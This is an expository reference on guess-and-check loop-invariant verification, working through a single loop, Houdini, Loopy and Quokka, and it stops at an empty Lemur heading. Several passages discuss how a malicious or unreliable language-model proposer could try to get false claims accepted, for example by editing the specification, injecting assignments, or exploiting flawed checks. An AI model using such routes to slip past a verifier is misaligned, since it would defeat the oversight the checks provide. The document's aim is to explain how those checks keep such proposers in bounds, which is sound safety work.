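# Why an unreliable invariant proposer cannot compromise a sound verifier

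## What is checked when an invariant is guessed

Program verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property in every execution, whatever the input or the length of the run, whereas testing covers only the runs that somebody tries. Loops are the main obstacle because a loop may repeat ten times or ten billion times, and no proof can check each iteration separately. An invariant makes a finite proof possible. It is a statement about the program's variables that is true every time execution reaches a given point, such as the top of the loop.

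Programmers seldom write invariants down, and the problem of finding them is undecidable. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) explains that no algorithm can produce an adequate invariant for every program and property. Many tools therefore guess. The proposer, a neural network or a large language model, generates a formula from the program, and a separate tool, the verifier, checks whether the formula is adequate. Each formula is called a candidate until the verifier has checked it.

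Proposers are often wrong. In *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 469 C programs, each with a single loop. With a basic prompt and fifteen attempts per program, the model produced an adequate invariant for 237 of them, about half. The paper still treats each of those 237 results as a proof because, in the method it calls guess-and-check, "soundness comes solely from proof checking." A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, whatever candidate it receives. A loop with one variable shows how a verifier can be sound even when the proposer is completely unreliable.

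### A loop and its specification

The state of a program is the value of all its variables at one moment, and an execution is a sequence of states, each of which follows from the one before by a step of the program. In the example the only variable is x. It starts at 3, and each round of the loop adds 7. Some outside signal, over which the program has no control, decides whether there is another round, so the loop may stop after any number of rounds or never. The integers are the unbounded ones of school arithmetic. (Machine integers have a largest value, and that changes some proofs.)

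The specification is the property the program should have, and someone chooses it before any guessing begins. In this example, the specification is that x never equals 700. The example follows one in *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a system that uses language models to speed up an existing verifier.

The specification is true. After 99 rounds x is 696, after 100 it is 703, and from then on it only grows. But a verifier that established this by running the loop would be relying on the fact that, in this example, x passes 700 early and stays above it. The general method is to find a formula that describes x at the top of the loop in every round, and to reason from that formula.

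### Three conditions, and why they are enough

Write the loop as "while B do S", where B is the test for another round and S is the body. Let P be what is true before the loop starts and Q what the specification demands when it ends. A candidate I has to meet three conditions:

- Start: every state that satisfies P satisfies I.
- Step: from every state that satisfies both I and B, running S once leads to a state that satisfies I.
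- Exit: every state that satisfies I but not B satisfies Q.

Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, call these initiation, consecution and sufficiency. A formula that meets the start and step conditions is an inductive invariant. (Usage varies a little, and *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* reserves the name for formulas that meet all three.)

The proof that the conditions suffice is an induction on the number of rounds. After zero rounds the state satisfies P, so by the start condition it satisfies I. Suppose the state satisfies I after k rounds and the loop runs once more. Then B is true, so the state satisfies both I and B, and by the step condition the state after k + 1 rounds satisfies I. The state therefore satisfies I after any number of rounds. When the loop ends, the state satisfies I and B is false, so by the exit condition the state satisfies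 Q.

In the running example, B depends on the outside signal and gives no information about x, so the conditions reduce to three statements about integers: 3 satisfies I; whenever x satisfies I, so does x + 7; and 700 does not satisfy I. The signal can end the loop after any round, so every value x takes is a possible final value. Proving that x is not 700 at the exit therefore also proves that x never equals 700 during the loop.

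In other loops, the exit check depends on the test B being false. Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, give a loop in which x starts at some non-negative n and y starts at 0. While x is above 0, each round subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y. At the end y should equal n. Their invariant is that x + y = n and x ≥ 0. On exit x is not above 0, so with x ≥ 0 it must be 0, and y = n follows. Without x ≥ 0, the invariant x + y = n still passes the start and step conditions, but it fails at the exit because x = −1 with y = n + 1 satisfies it and gives the wrong y.

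These ideas predate language models. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) contains the induction. It attaches a proposition, or tag, to each connection in a flowchart and imposes a condition on each command so that nobody can choose the tags arbitrarily. Floyd foresaw that the programmer would tag the entrances and one point in each innermost loop, and a program would fill in the remaining tags and try to prove the whole. A language model now has the programmer's role. Two years later, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* turned the loop argument into a rule of inference for program text. Hoare noted that the rule shows what is true if the loop ends, but not that it will end. Termination needs a separate argument, usually based on a quantity that decreases with every round and cannot decrease forever.

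### Asking for a counterexample

A verification condition is a logical formula whose validity implies that the program, with the given invariant, meets its specification. A formula is valid if it is true for all values of its variables. The verification-condition generator is a program that turns the code, specification and candidate invariant into these formulas, one for each of the three conditions above. For the candidate "x ≠ 700", the step condition becomes "for all integers x, if x ≠ 700 then x + 7 ≠ 700".

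An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver usually does the checking. It decides whether some choice of values makes a formula true, where the formula may involve integers, real numbers, arrays and other data. The survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* lists uses from hardware verification to scheduling. The verifier must establish that a formula is always true, so it submits the negation, and the solver searches for values that make the original formula false. For the step condition just given, the solver checks whether any integer x satisfies x ≠ 700 and x + 7 = 700. It returns "satisfiable" with x = 693.

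If the solver had returned "unsatisfiable", there would be no counterexample among the infinitely many integers, and the condition would be proved. The solver derives this result from the formula, since testing every integer would never end. It may also return "unknown" or time out.

The division of labour is useful because answering these questions is much easier than searching for an invariant. In their 2023 paper, Kamath and colleagues point out that the three checks for their small loop fall within a decidable logic, which means that a procedure exists that always ends with the right answer. No such procedure exists for finding the invariant. The candidates for the running loop are equally easy to check because they involve only addition, comparison and remainders by a fixed number.

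### Five guesses

Suppose a proposer offers five candidates for the running loop, one after another.

| Candidate | Start: does 3 satisfy it? | Step: does adding 7 preserve it? | Exit: does it exclude 700? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | yes | yes | no | rejected |
| x ≤ 100 | yes | no: 94 goes to 101 | yes | rejected |
| x ≠ 700 | yes | no: 693 goes to 700 | yes | rejected |
| false | no | yes, as no state satisfies it | yes, for the same reason | rejected |
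| x mod 7 = 3 | yes | yes | yes | accepted |

The candidate "x > 0" is true and inductive but too weak. It allows x = 700, which the solver returns as a counterexample to the exit condition. Language models produce such guesses in practice. In an example from *Loop Invariant Generation* (Bharti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a model proposed sn = i − 1 for a benchmark program with variables i, size and sn. The guess passed the start and step conditions but failed the exit condition. The solver Z3 found the state i = 0, size = −2, sn = −1, which satisfies the guess and fails the loop's test, but the specification requires sn = 0.

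"x ≤ 100" is false, since x passes 100 in the fourteenth round. Believing it would be dangerous because it implies that x is never 700. Testing it on the first thirteen rounds would reveal no exception. Tools such as Daikon, which infer invariants from observed runs, have this weakness. As Pinto and colleagues note, the inferred invariants are guaranteed only for the observed executions. The step condition covers every state up to 100, regardless of how many rounds anyone has observed. It fails at 94, because the next round takes x past 100.

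The candidate "x ≠ 700" merely repeats the specification. It is true in every round, but it fails the step condition because 693 satisfies it and steps to 700. A state that satisfies the candidate but steps to one that does not is called a counterexample to induction. The program never reaches 693, because 693 is a multiple of 7 and x always leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. But the candidate does not exclude 693, and the step condition has to cover every state that satisfies the candidate, reachable or not, because the proof is supposed to establish which states are reachable.

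No state satisfies the candidate "false". It passes the step and exit conditions because they only test states that satisfy the candidate, and it would pass them even if the specification did not hold. The start condition rejects it because x begins at 3, and 3 does not satisfy "false".

That leaves "x mod 7 = 3", meaning that x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. The number 3 leaves that remainder, adding 7 does not change it, and 700 leaves remainder 0 because it is 7 times 100. All three queries therefore come back unsatisfiable, and the verifier accepts.

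Other candidates would also pass. The remedy for a counterexample to induction is to revise or strengthen the candidate until it excludes the offending state. *CIll* (2026), a system that feeds such states back to a language model, treats the helper statements it collects this way. Excluding one state at a time is slow here. If we exclude 693, the solver returns 686; if we exclude 686, it returns 679. After 7 comes 0, then −7, and the exclusions never end unless somebody adds x > 0. The candidate then becomes "x > 0, and x is none of 7, 14, 21, ..., 700", which passes all three conditions. Each of the hundred exclusions fails the step condition alone, but all 101 statements together pass. A clumsy invariant like this works as well in a proof as an elegant one. Verifiers do produce such invariants. Pinto and colleagues show one with 21 alternatives for a loop that adds 3 to x and subtracts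 5 from y, which a language model then condensed to 5x + 3y = 300.

### The claim and its premises

The central claim can now be put exactly. Fix a program, a specification, and the three conditions that they generate. Then:

*For every candidate I, if the check accepts I, then the program meets its specification.*

Suppose the check accepts I. Because the check is sound, all three conditions hold for I, and by the induction above the program meets its specification. The only fact about I that this proof uses is that it passed the check, so the conclusion does not depend on how often the proposer is right, how it works, or what goals its builders or the proposer itself might have.

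Suppose a proposer randomly picks a number m from 2 to 10 and a remainder r below m, and offers the candidate "x mod m = r". Adding 7 preserves the remainder only when m divides 7, so m must be 7, and the start condition then forces r to be 3. Only one of the 54 possible candidates therefore passes. If the proposer happens to pick it, the verifier proves that x never equals 700. This proof is as strong as one by a mathematician who saw the pattern, and it doesn't depend on the other 53 candidates.

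A malicious proposer might try to get a false specification accepted, such as the claim that x never equals 703, which the program violates after 100 rounds. Its candidate invariant must admit 3, or it fails at the start. If the candidate also passes the step condition, it must admit 10, then 17, and so on up to 703, so it fails at the exit. The candidate "x ≤ 696" fits the first 99 rounds and excludes 703, but it fails the step condition because the program goes from 696 to 703. More attempts do not help, because every candidate fails a sound check if the program violates its specification. If the check only tested candidates on a finite set of runs, a persistent proposer would eventually find a false formula that fitted them all.

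The claim rests on assumptions about everything except the proposer. The program, the specification and the conditions must be independent of the guess. If the same language model could also edit the specification, it could replace "x never equals 700" with "x is an integer", and the verifier would correctly prove the replacement instead of the intended property.

The proposer must also supply only the candidate invariant. Bharti and colleagues do this with a template that contains the three conditions and a gap for I. If a tool pastes the candidate into the program's text, it needs to guard against candidates that change the program. In C, "x == 3" is a claim that x equals 3, but "x = 3" sets x to 3. Wei and colleagues filter out candidates that contain assignments or increments before the verifier sees them. Some tools also let the verifier assume the candidate while it works on the specification,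 which is safe only if a separate check proves the candidate.

The remaining premise is that the check is sound, and small mistakes can easily break it. Bharti and colleagues accept a candidate when Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all three negated conditions. That rule is right, but it requires three separate queries, and their printed listing asserts all three negations before checking satisfiability once. An SMT solver joins the assertions in a query with "and", so if the listing were run literally, the solver would look for values that violate all three conditions at once. When the candidate is "x > 0", no values violate the start condition, so the combined query would be unsatisfiable. The candidate would then pass for any specification, including the false one about 703, because of a fault in the check and not in the proposer.

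The trusted base is the set of components whose faults could let a false claim pass. Here it contains the specification, the encoding (the mathematical model of the program on which the check runs, with its unbounded integers), the verification-condition generator and the solver. Hoare gave a version of this list in 1969. He wrote that the proof carries over to the real machine provided that the implementation of the language conforms to the axioms used, and he worked through three treatments of integer overflow to show that more than one set of axioms is possible. The proposer is outside the trusted base, however accurate or inaccurate it is.

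### What a rejection means

The verifier rejected four of the five guesses even though the program was correct, so a rejection does not show that a program is faulty. The candidate invariant may be false, like "x ≤ 100", true but too weak, or true but not inductive. It may also fail to parse, or the solver may run out of time. In their 2024 experiment with GPT-4, Kamath and colleagues gave each of the provers behind their checker 3 seconds. They had already removed the programs known to be incorrect, and the basic prompt's failure to find adequate invariants for 232 of the remaining programs does not show that those programs are faulty. A symbolic tool or a better guess might still prove each one.

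Showing that a program is wrong requires an execution that begins in a permitted starting state and ends by breaking the specification. For the claim about 703, such an execution exists and is a hundred steps long. The state 693 is not such an execution, although a solver prints it in much the same format. *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a tool that passes on both the counterexample and the name of the condition it violates. This helps a proposer repair its guess but does not settle whether the program could ever reach that state. Wei and colleagues separate these cases with a verifier that returns proved, refuted or inconclusive, and they draw no conclusion about the program from an inconclusive result.

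A verifier or search is complete if it eventually accepts every true claim of a stated class. Soundness and completeness are independent. A verifier that rejected every candidate would be sound but useless, and one that accepted every candidate would be complete but unsound. Floyd required a set of verification conditions to be sound, which he called consistency, and considered completeness preferable but not always possible. His notion of completeness is narrower. It means that whenever a condition fails, some state satisfies the tag before a command and breaks the tag after it. For the true invariant "x ≠ 700", 693 is such a state, so a set of conditions can be complete in Floyd's sense and still reject a true invariant.

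For a loop that meets its specification, a suitable invariant always exists in principle: the set of all states the program can reach at the top of the loop. This set passes the start and step conditions by construction, and it passes the exit condition because the specification holds. In the running example, the set is 3, 10, 17 and so on, and a short formula describes it. For other programs, the set may have no description in the language the solver accepts, or none that anyone has found. A poor proposer can leave a true claim unproved forever, and the central claim does not rule this out.

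## Houdini: filtering many guesses that rely on one another

A verifier that tests candidates one at a time rejects some that would pass if tested together. In the running loop, "x ≠ 700" failed because it does not exclude 693, but it passes the step condition if "x mod 7 = 3" is also assumed. When a proposer offers many formulas, we therefore want to find which of them together form an inductive invariant. Testing every combination is impractical for many candidates, since n candidates have 2ⁿ subsets. The Houdini algorithm finds the largest inductive subset in at most n + 1 passes.

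Flanagan and Leino (2000), in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, built it for a checker of Java programs. ESC/Java looks for errors such as using a null reference (one that points to no object) or reading past the end of an array. It examines one routine at a time and relies on annotations for what it needs to know about the others. A precondition states what must be true when a routine starts, a postcondition what is true when it returns, and an object invariant what is true of an object's fields between calls. Programmers were reluctant to write these, and annotating an existing program went at a few hundred lines an hour. Houdini guesses them instead:

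1. Generate a large, finite stock of candidates from the program text and insert them all.
2. Run the checker, which assumes every candidate wherever it may rely on an annotation, and tests every candidate wherever an annotation has to hold.
3. Delete each candidate that the checker refutes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass refutes nothing.

Houdini generates its guesses from templates that mostly ignore what the program does. For an integer field f, it guesses f < e, f ≤ e, f = e, f ≠ e, f ≥ e and f > e, where e is an integer field declared earlier in the same class or a constant such as −1, 0 or 1. For a reference, it guesses that the reference is not null. For an array, it also guesses that the elements are not null and generates various comparisons between the array's length and other values. For a boolean field, it guesses both "f is true" and "f is false". It makes similar guesses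 for parameters and return values. Many of these guesses contradict each other, so many must be wrong.

### Two variables and four candidates

The filter works the same way on loops, where it is easier to follow. Suppose x and y start at 0, and each iteration sets y to x and then adds 1 to x. The proposer generates four candidate invariants, all of which hold before the first iteration.

| Candidate | Pass one | Pass two | Pass three |
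|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | kept | kept | kept |
| y ≥ 0 | kept | kept | kept |
| x ≤ 5 | dropped: x goes from 5 to 6 | | |
| y ≤ 5 | kept | dropped: if x is 6, y becomes 6 | |

In the first pass, the checker assumes all four candidates before a round and tests each one after it. "x ≤ 5" fails at x = 5. "y ≤ 5" passes because the new y is the old x, which the checker still assumes is at most 5. The second pass no longer assumes "x ≤ 5". The state x = 6, y = 5 satisfies the three remaining candidates and steps to y = 6, so "y ≤ 5" fails too. The third pass assumes only "x ≥ 0" and "y ≥ 0", and both hold after the round.

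Of the two survivors, "y ≥ 0" depends on "x ≥ 0". On its own, "y ≥ 0" fails the step condition, because the state x = −1, y = 0 satisfies the candidate but steps to y = −1. A verifier that tested the candidates separately would therefore have rejected "y ≥ 0".

### Why the assumptions are not circular

The proof is the last pass, which assumes only the surviving guesses. The earlier passes are only a search, so the proof doesn't rely on them. Assuming unproved guesses in order to prove them can look circular, especially since pass one used one false guess to support another, but those steps are not part of the proof.

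That pass shows that the survivors, joined by "and", meet the start and step conditions, so the induction for a single invariant covers them. The induction is not circular, because it uses the survivors after round k to prove them after round k + 1. For example, "y ≥ 0" after round k + 1 depends on "x ≥ 0" after round k. The argument would be circular if it derived "x ≥ 0" and "y ≥ 0" from each other at the same moment.

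Stopping early would be a mistake. After one pass the stock still contains "y ≤ 5", which is false from the seventh round on.

For annotations on methods, calls take the place of rounds. The checker assumes a routine's preconditions at the start of its body and tests the preconditions of other routines where the body calls them, later in the execution. Recursive routines need no special treatment. The start condition corresponds to the program's entry point. Houdini gives the main method only one precondition, about the arguments, which the Java run-time system guarantees. If Houdini also guessed "false" there, no state could satisfy it, the body of main would pass every test vacuously, and false annotations throughout the program could survive. For the other routines, Houdini deliberately guesses "false". If the guess survives, the program never calls that routine, and the programmer has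 found dead code.

### The survivors are the largest inductive subset

Flanagan and Leino state that the result is the unique maximal valid subset of the stock and leave the proof to a companion paper. The proof for a loop is short. A set of candidates is inductive if its members, joined by "and", meet the start and step conditions. Let T be any inductive subset of the stock, and assume for now that the checker refutes a candidate only if a real counterexample exists.

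The current set starts as the whole stock, so it contains T before the first pass. Suppose it still contains T before a given pass, and let c be any candidate in T. Since T is inductive, c holds at the start, and one round takes any state that satisfies all of T to a state that satisfies c. Any state that satisfies every current candidate satisfies all of T, so the checker finds no counterexample to c, and c stays. This applies to every member of T in every pass, so all of T survives to the end.

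The final set is inductive because the last pass refuted nothing. It is the largest inductive subset of the candidates and contains all the others, so joining its members with "and" gives the strongest invariant that can be built this way from the candidates. If any selection of candidates is enough to prove the specification, the final set is enough too.

Bad guesses therefore cannot make Houdini remove good ones. When more guesses are added, the earlier survivors are still an inductive subset of the larger set, so they survive again. Contradictory guesses are also harmless. No starting state satisfies both "f < 0" and "f ≥ 0", so at least one of them fails there and Houdini removes it.

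In the running loop example, Houdini starts with five guesses: "x > 0", "x ≤ 100", "x ≠ 700", "false" and "x mod 7 = 3". The first pass drops "false" because it fails the start condition. The other four survive that pass because no state satisfies all five guesses, so they satisfy the step condition vacuously. The second pass drops "x ≤ 100". The third drops nothing, leaving "x > 0", "x ≠ 700" and "x mod 7 = 3". Without "x mod 7 = 3" among the guesses, Houdini would have dropped "x ≠ 700" one pass after "x ≤ 100", leaving only "x > 0", which is too weak.

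Every pass except the last drops at least one candidate, so n candidates need at most n + 1 passes, a bound that *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (2017) also gives. Some loops need all n + 1. The example becomes one of them if we add a variable z, which starts at 0 and takes the value of y just before y takes the value of x, and use only the candidates "x ≤ 5", "y ≤ 5" and "z ≤ 5". Houdini drops these one per pass, in that order, and a fourth pass confirms that nothing is left to drop.

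Finding the largest inductive subset takes less computation than solving related problems. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) addresses the problem of finding all the minimal inductive subsets, those that contain no smaller inductive subset. It treats listing them all as intractable and collects a sample within a fixed limit on verifier calls.

### What the filter loses

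The maximality proof assumed that the checker refutes a candidate only when there is a real counterexample. But provers sometimes fail to prove true formulas, and the filter then drops a good candidate and may also drop others that rely on it. In their 2023 paper on Loopy, a tool discussed below, Kamath and colleagues point out that blaming the wrong candidate affects only optimality. The filter may miss a valid subset, but if the checker accepts the set that remains, that set is still inductive. The filter, like the proposer, is therefore outside the trusted base.

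Houdini can also drop a true candidate because the other candidates needed to prove it are missing. *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016), which studies Houdini inside a verifier for GPU programs, gives an example. If the candidates had also included "x ≠ z" and "y ≠ z", Houdini would have kept all three.

The most serious restriction is that Houdini only joins candidates with "and". Flanagan and Leino describe a method that stores a value at position j of a list of length n and returns the value that was there before. If j equals n, the list grows by one and there may be no old value to return. The right postcondition is "j = n or the result is not null". Neither half is true in every call, so Houdini drops both if they are separate candidates, and it never tries the combination. A person can add the whole disjunction as a single candidate. The restriction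 keeps the maximum number of passes linear in the number of candidates, whereas arbitrary combinations could require exponentially many.

### Results on four Java programs

Flanagan and Leino tried Houdini on four programs that people had already tested and used. The table shows how many properties ESC/Java tried to prove, and how many warnings it issued where it failed, before and after Houdini added its surviving annotations. The largest program, Cobalt, appears twice because its libraries came without annotations, so they tried two sets of assumptions about the libraries.

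| Program | Lines | Checks | Warnings before | Warnings after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java2Html | 500 | 184 | 56 | 11 |
| WebSampler | 2,000 | 752 | 252 | 41 |
| PachyClient | 11,000 | 3,492 | 1,250 | 545 |
| Cobalt, pessimistic about libraries | 36,000 | 12,126 | 3,679 | 2,037 |
| Cobalt, optimistic about libraries | 36,000 | 21,511 | 3,615 | 774 |

For Cobalt, the templates produced 25,703 candidates, of which 31% were valid. That percentage overstates how well the templates guessed, since it includes guesses that hold in every Java program, such as that an array's length is at least −1. Although most candidates were wrong, the valid ones still removed most of the warnings when the library assumptions were optimistic.

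Many of the remaining warnings were false alarms. Seven of the eleven for Java2Html concerned type casts, for which Houdini had no templates, but the other four pointed to real errors, including a crash on input lines longer than 1,024 characters. In Cobalt, reviewers spent nine hours on a hundred warnings and found three real errors. Houdini's run on Cobalt took 62 hours, exceeding the 16-hour limit set for an overnight run.

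### A checker that was unsound by design

The induction argument needs a checker that lets a candidate survive only if it passes. ESC/Java did not meet this requirement and was not designed to. *Extended Static Checking for Java* (Flanagan, Leino et al., 2002) defines soundness as reporting some error whenever the program has one. The paper calls soundness desirable but considers it a mistake to insist on it in an engineering tool, which succeeds if it finds enough errors to be worth running.

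ESC/Java's treatment of loops shows how this affects Houdini. By default, ESC/Java follows a loop for one full round plus one more evaluation of the loop's test, and ignores every longer execution. Suppose a method runs the loop from the running example and returns x. The checker then considers only the return values 3 and 10. Houdini would therefore keep the postconditions "the result is at most 100" and "the result is never 703", although the method can return 703 after a hundred rounds. Flanagan and colleagues chose this default for practical reasons. On a 41,000-line program, following loops for two rounds took 20% longer and produced one new warning of plausible interest. ESC/Java also offered a sound treatment of loops, but users had to supply the invariants, and even experts found it difficult to write ones that were correct and strong enough.

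The checker had other gaps. It ignored arithmetic overflow, and it trusted without checking the programmer's list of the variables a routine may change.

Houdini's optimistic strategy for libraries introduces an unsoundness of its own, which Flanagan and Leino acknowledge. Houdini guesses, for instance, that a library method never returns null, and the checker assumes this while it examines the calling code. Without the library's source code, nothing tests the guess against what the method does. Flanagan and Leino also had to keep contradictory guesses out of the library guesses, because contradictions are harmless only where the checker tests the guesses as well as assuming them. If Houdini guessed both "the result is negative" and "the result is at least 0" for a library method, neither guess would be refuted, and ESC/Java would conclude that the method never returns and skip all the code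 after the call.

### Loopy: the same filter on language-model guesses

Two decades later, Kamath and colleagues built Loopy, which replaces the templates with a language model and the checker with Frama-C, a verification tool for C that they treat as sound. The model proposes a set of candidate invariants for a program, and Frama-C tests the set as a whole. If the set fails, Loopy prompts the model again, up to fifteen times. If all the attempts fail, Loopy pools their candidates and runs Houdini on them, also removing any that Frama-C cannot parse.

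In one program from Kamath and colleagues' 2024 paper, x starts at 0 and n is positive. In each round of a loop, if the variable input is not 0, the program adds 1 to x and exits the loop if x has reached n. Any round that does not exit then gives input a new, arbitrary value. At the end, x should equal n. Some of the model's answers contained "if input is 0, then x < n" and others contained "if input is not 0, then x < n", but no answer was adequate on its own.

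The two statements depend on each other, as "y ≥ 0" depended on "x ≥ 0". The exit condition needs "if input is not 0, then x < n", because otherwise x could already be n when the loop adds 1. But on its own, that statement fails the step condition. If input is 0 and x is n, the round leaves x unchanged, and input may then become nonzero. The statement about input being 0 excludes that state. Houdini keeps both statements when they are pooled, and together they prove the property.

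Fifteen attempts per program with GPT-4 gave these numbers of proofs on the 469 single-loop programs:

| Prompt | Without Houdini | With Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 237 | 327 |
| Detailed, with an explanation of invariants and hints | 293 | 383 |

With either prompt, Loopy verified 90 more programs when it used the filter, without making any more requests to the model. The authors conclude that the models were better at producing the ingredients of an invariant than a whole one. The filter also narrowed the gap between models, and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 370 programs with it. When Loopy used seven of the fifteen requests to ask GPT-4 to repair failed candidates, using Frama-C's error messages, the total rose to 398.

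Ultimate Automizer, a symbolic verifier that uses no language model, proved 430 of the same programs, compared with Loopy's 398. It averaged 23 seconds on a sample of fifty programs, compared with 186 for Loopy. But Loopy proved 31 programs that Ultimate did not, so together the two tools proved 461. On 169 programs with arrays, Loopy proved 127 and Ultimate proved 12.

The 71 single-loop programs that Loopy failed to prove show the filter's limits again. In 44 of them the invariant needed an "or", typically because the loop changes its behaviour partway through. In one such program, x and y rise together until x reaches 50, then x keeps rising while y falls, so each phase needs its own description. In nine others the candidates were too imprecise. For one of these, Loopy found the inductive set "k = x + y + z", "x ≤ y" and "y = z", but the proof needed x = y. Houdini can only select from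 the candidates it is given, so it could not strengthen "x ≤ y" to "x = y". An additional guess of "y ≤ x" would have completed the proof. In another ten programs the model supplied an adequate invariant, but the checker, Frama-C, could not verify it, in one case because it lacked axioms for remainders.

Wei and colleagues later dropped the filter. Quokka tests directly whether each of the model's guesses is valid and whether it helps to prove the property.

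## Lemur and Quokka: language-model guesses used as assumptions

Quokka tests whether a guess helps by giving it to the verifier as an assumption. The verifier tries to prove the specification under that assumption, and a separate query checks whether the guess is true. Lemur, an earlier system, works on the same principle but can also use one guess as an assumption when proving another. Assuming a good guess can make a hard specification easy to prove, but if the guess is false, any specification can become provable. The soundness of both systems therefore depends on how they treat unproved guesses.

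### Asserting a guess and assuming it

Many verifiers let users add "assert" and "assume" statements to a program. "Assert F" requires the verifier to prove that F is true whenever execution reaches that point, and "assume F" lets it treat F as true from there on. A run that reaches a false assertion counts as a violation, while a run that reaches a false assumption stops there, and the verifier ignores anything that would have happened later.

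Here is the running loop with a guess q assumed at the top and the specification asserted directly after it:

```
x = 3;
while (true) {
    assume(q);
    assert(x != 700);
    if (!signal()) break;
    x = x + 7;
}
```

Suppose q is "x ≤ 100". In a run, x takes the values 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the run stops at the assumption when x is 101. No run of this modified program reaches 700, so a sound verifier can prove the assertion. It could also prove the false claim "x ≠ 703". If q is "false", every run stops when it first reaches the top of the loop. No run reaches the assertion, so the verifier can prove anything written there, even "x ≠ 3".

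In these cases, the verifier's answers are correct for the modified program but don't necessarily hold for the original.

*Assume Statements*, part of the documentation for the Java verifier OpenJML, shows the same effect. A method assumes i > 0, then assumes i < 0, then asserts "false", and OpenJML reports no error. The documentation adds that such a contradiction may be harder to spot in practice, because half of it may come from the method's precondition.

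Another of its examples searches an array for a zero. The loop increases an index i until it finds one, and an assumption inside the loop states that i lies within the array. OpenJML verifies the method, but if the array contains no zero, the real program runs past the end. The assumption excludes exactly those runs from the proof. OpenJML's documentation therefore recommends turning assumptions into assertions, or proving them independently, before trusting a verification.

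Some assumptions cannot be proved from the program alone. Sourceware's *Pragma Assume* describes an Ada statement meant for assuming facts about the external environment, such as that a certain integer type has at least 64 bits. But the program itself determines whether a guess about x in the example loop is true, so the verifier can be made to check it.

This check has to use the original program. In the modified program, every run that breaks q stops at the assumption, so an assertion of q placed directly after it can never fail. Even "false" would pass. Two guesses could also support each other in this way. At any one visit to the top of the loop, "x ≤ 100" follows from "x < 101" and "x < 101" follows from "x ≤ 100", but both are false from the fourteenth round on. (Houdini's candidates can safely rely on one another because Houdini assumes them before a round and tests them after it.)

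### Quokka's two queries

In Quokka, a guess is a formula together with a place in the program, normally the beginning of a loop. Wei and colleagues call the specification the target, and write it as a formula with a place too. For each guess, Quokka sends two queries to a verifier:

1. Is the guess true in every run of the original program?
2. Is the target true in every run of the program with the guess assumed?

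The verifier answers each query with T for proved, F for refuted or U for inconclusive. The procedure requires that the verifier answer T only if every run satisfies the property and F only if some run violates it. Three rules turn the answers to the two queries into an outcome for the target.

| Rule | Query 1: the guess | Query 2: the target under the guess | Outcome for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
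| DEC-FALSE | any answer | refuted | refuted |
| DEC-PROP | proved | proved or inconclusive | same as query 2 |
| DEC-U | refuted or inconclusive | proved or inconclusive | inconclusive |

Exactly one rule applies to each of the nine possible pairs of answers. Quokka runs the two queries in parallel to save time, so the verifier may try to prove the target under an assumption that turns out to be false. This does no harm, because under the rules the target counts as proved only after query 1 has proved the guess.

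Quokka's queries differ from the three conditions for an inductive invariant. Its usual verifier, Ultimate Automizer, searches for invariants itself, which is partly why Wei and colleagues chose it over Frama-C. Because the verifier may find the missing helper statements, the guess only has to be true, not inductive. The verifier may also add its own facts when it checks the target.

The five guesses from the beginning of this reference fare as follows when the target is "x ≠ 700".

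| Guess | Query 1: true in the original program? | Query 2: target holds under the guess? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | refuted at x = 3 | proved, as no run reaches the target | inconclusive |
| x ≤ 100 | refuted at x = 101 | proved, as every run stops by 101 | inconclusive |
| x > 0 | proved | proved or inconclusive | same as query 2 |
| x ≠ 700 | as hard as the original problem | proved at once | proved only if query 1 is |
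| x mod 7 = 3 | proved | proved, as 700 leaves remainder 0 | proved |

The table gives a refutation or a proof wherever one exists and is easy to find. A weaker verifier might return "inconclusive" in some of these cases, so it could miss a proof, but it could not produce a false one.

The guess "x > 0" is weak but not false. It is true in every round, so assuming it leaves the program's runs unchanged. The three-condition check can reject the guess for allowing 700, but query 2 cannot, since no run reaches 700. If the verifier proves the target, it has found the remainder argument or an equivalent without help from the guess. If it finds nothing, the outcome is inconclusive.

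"x ≠ 700" is useless in a different way. It repeats the target, so query 2 is trivial and query 1 is the original problem. Wei and colleagues often saw models do this in their tests. "x mod 7 = 3" splits the problem into two easy queries. The verifier can prove the guess by checking a single round, and can show that the target follows by checking a single number.

### Why both definite outcomes are correct

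By Quokka's soundness theorem, if the rules yield "proved", the target is true in every run of the original program, and if they yield "refuted", some run violates it. The proof of the theorem uses only the soundness of the verifier and the meaning of an assumption.

Only DEC-PROP can yield "proved", and only when both queries returned "proved". By query 1, the guess is true every time a run of the original program reaches the guess's location, so the assumption never stops the run. Every run of the original program is therefore also a run of the modified program, and by query 2 the target is true in it. The original program therefore meets its specification.

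Only DEC-FALSE can produce the verdict "refuted", and it requires query 2 to be refuted. Some run of the modified program therefore violates the target. An assumption changes no variables and only lets a run continue or stops it, so up to the violation, this run passes through the same states as a run of the original program. The original program therefore violates the target at the same point. This argument does not use the result of query 1, so a violation found under a false guess is still real.

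Suppose the loop's target is the false claim "x ≠ 703" and the guess is "x ≤ 1000". The guess is wrong, since x reaches 1004. With the guess assumed, a run still gets from 3 to 703, where the verifier finds a violation that also exists in the original program. If the guess is instead "x ≤ 696", the assumption stops the run at 703, just before the assertion, so the verifier proves query 2. But it refutes query 1 at 703, so the outcome is inconclusive.

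A false assumption can hide a violation but cannot create one, so "proved" requires an answer to both queries, while "refuted" requires only one.

The second half depends on the verifier returning "refuted" only when a run from the starting state breaks the property. If the verifier returned F because of an unreachable counterexample to induction, such as 693 in the running loop, Quokka could declare a correct program faulty.

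### Lemur: a stack of goals

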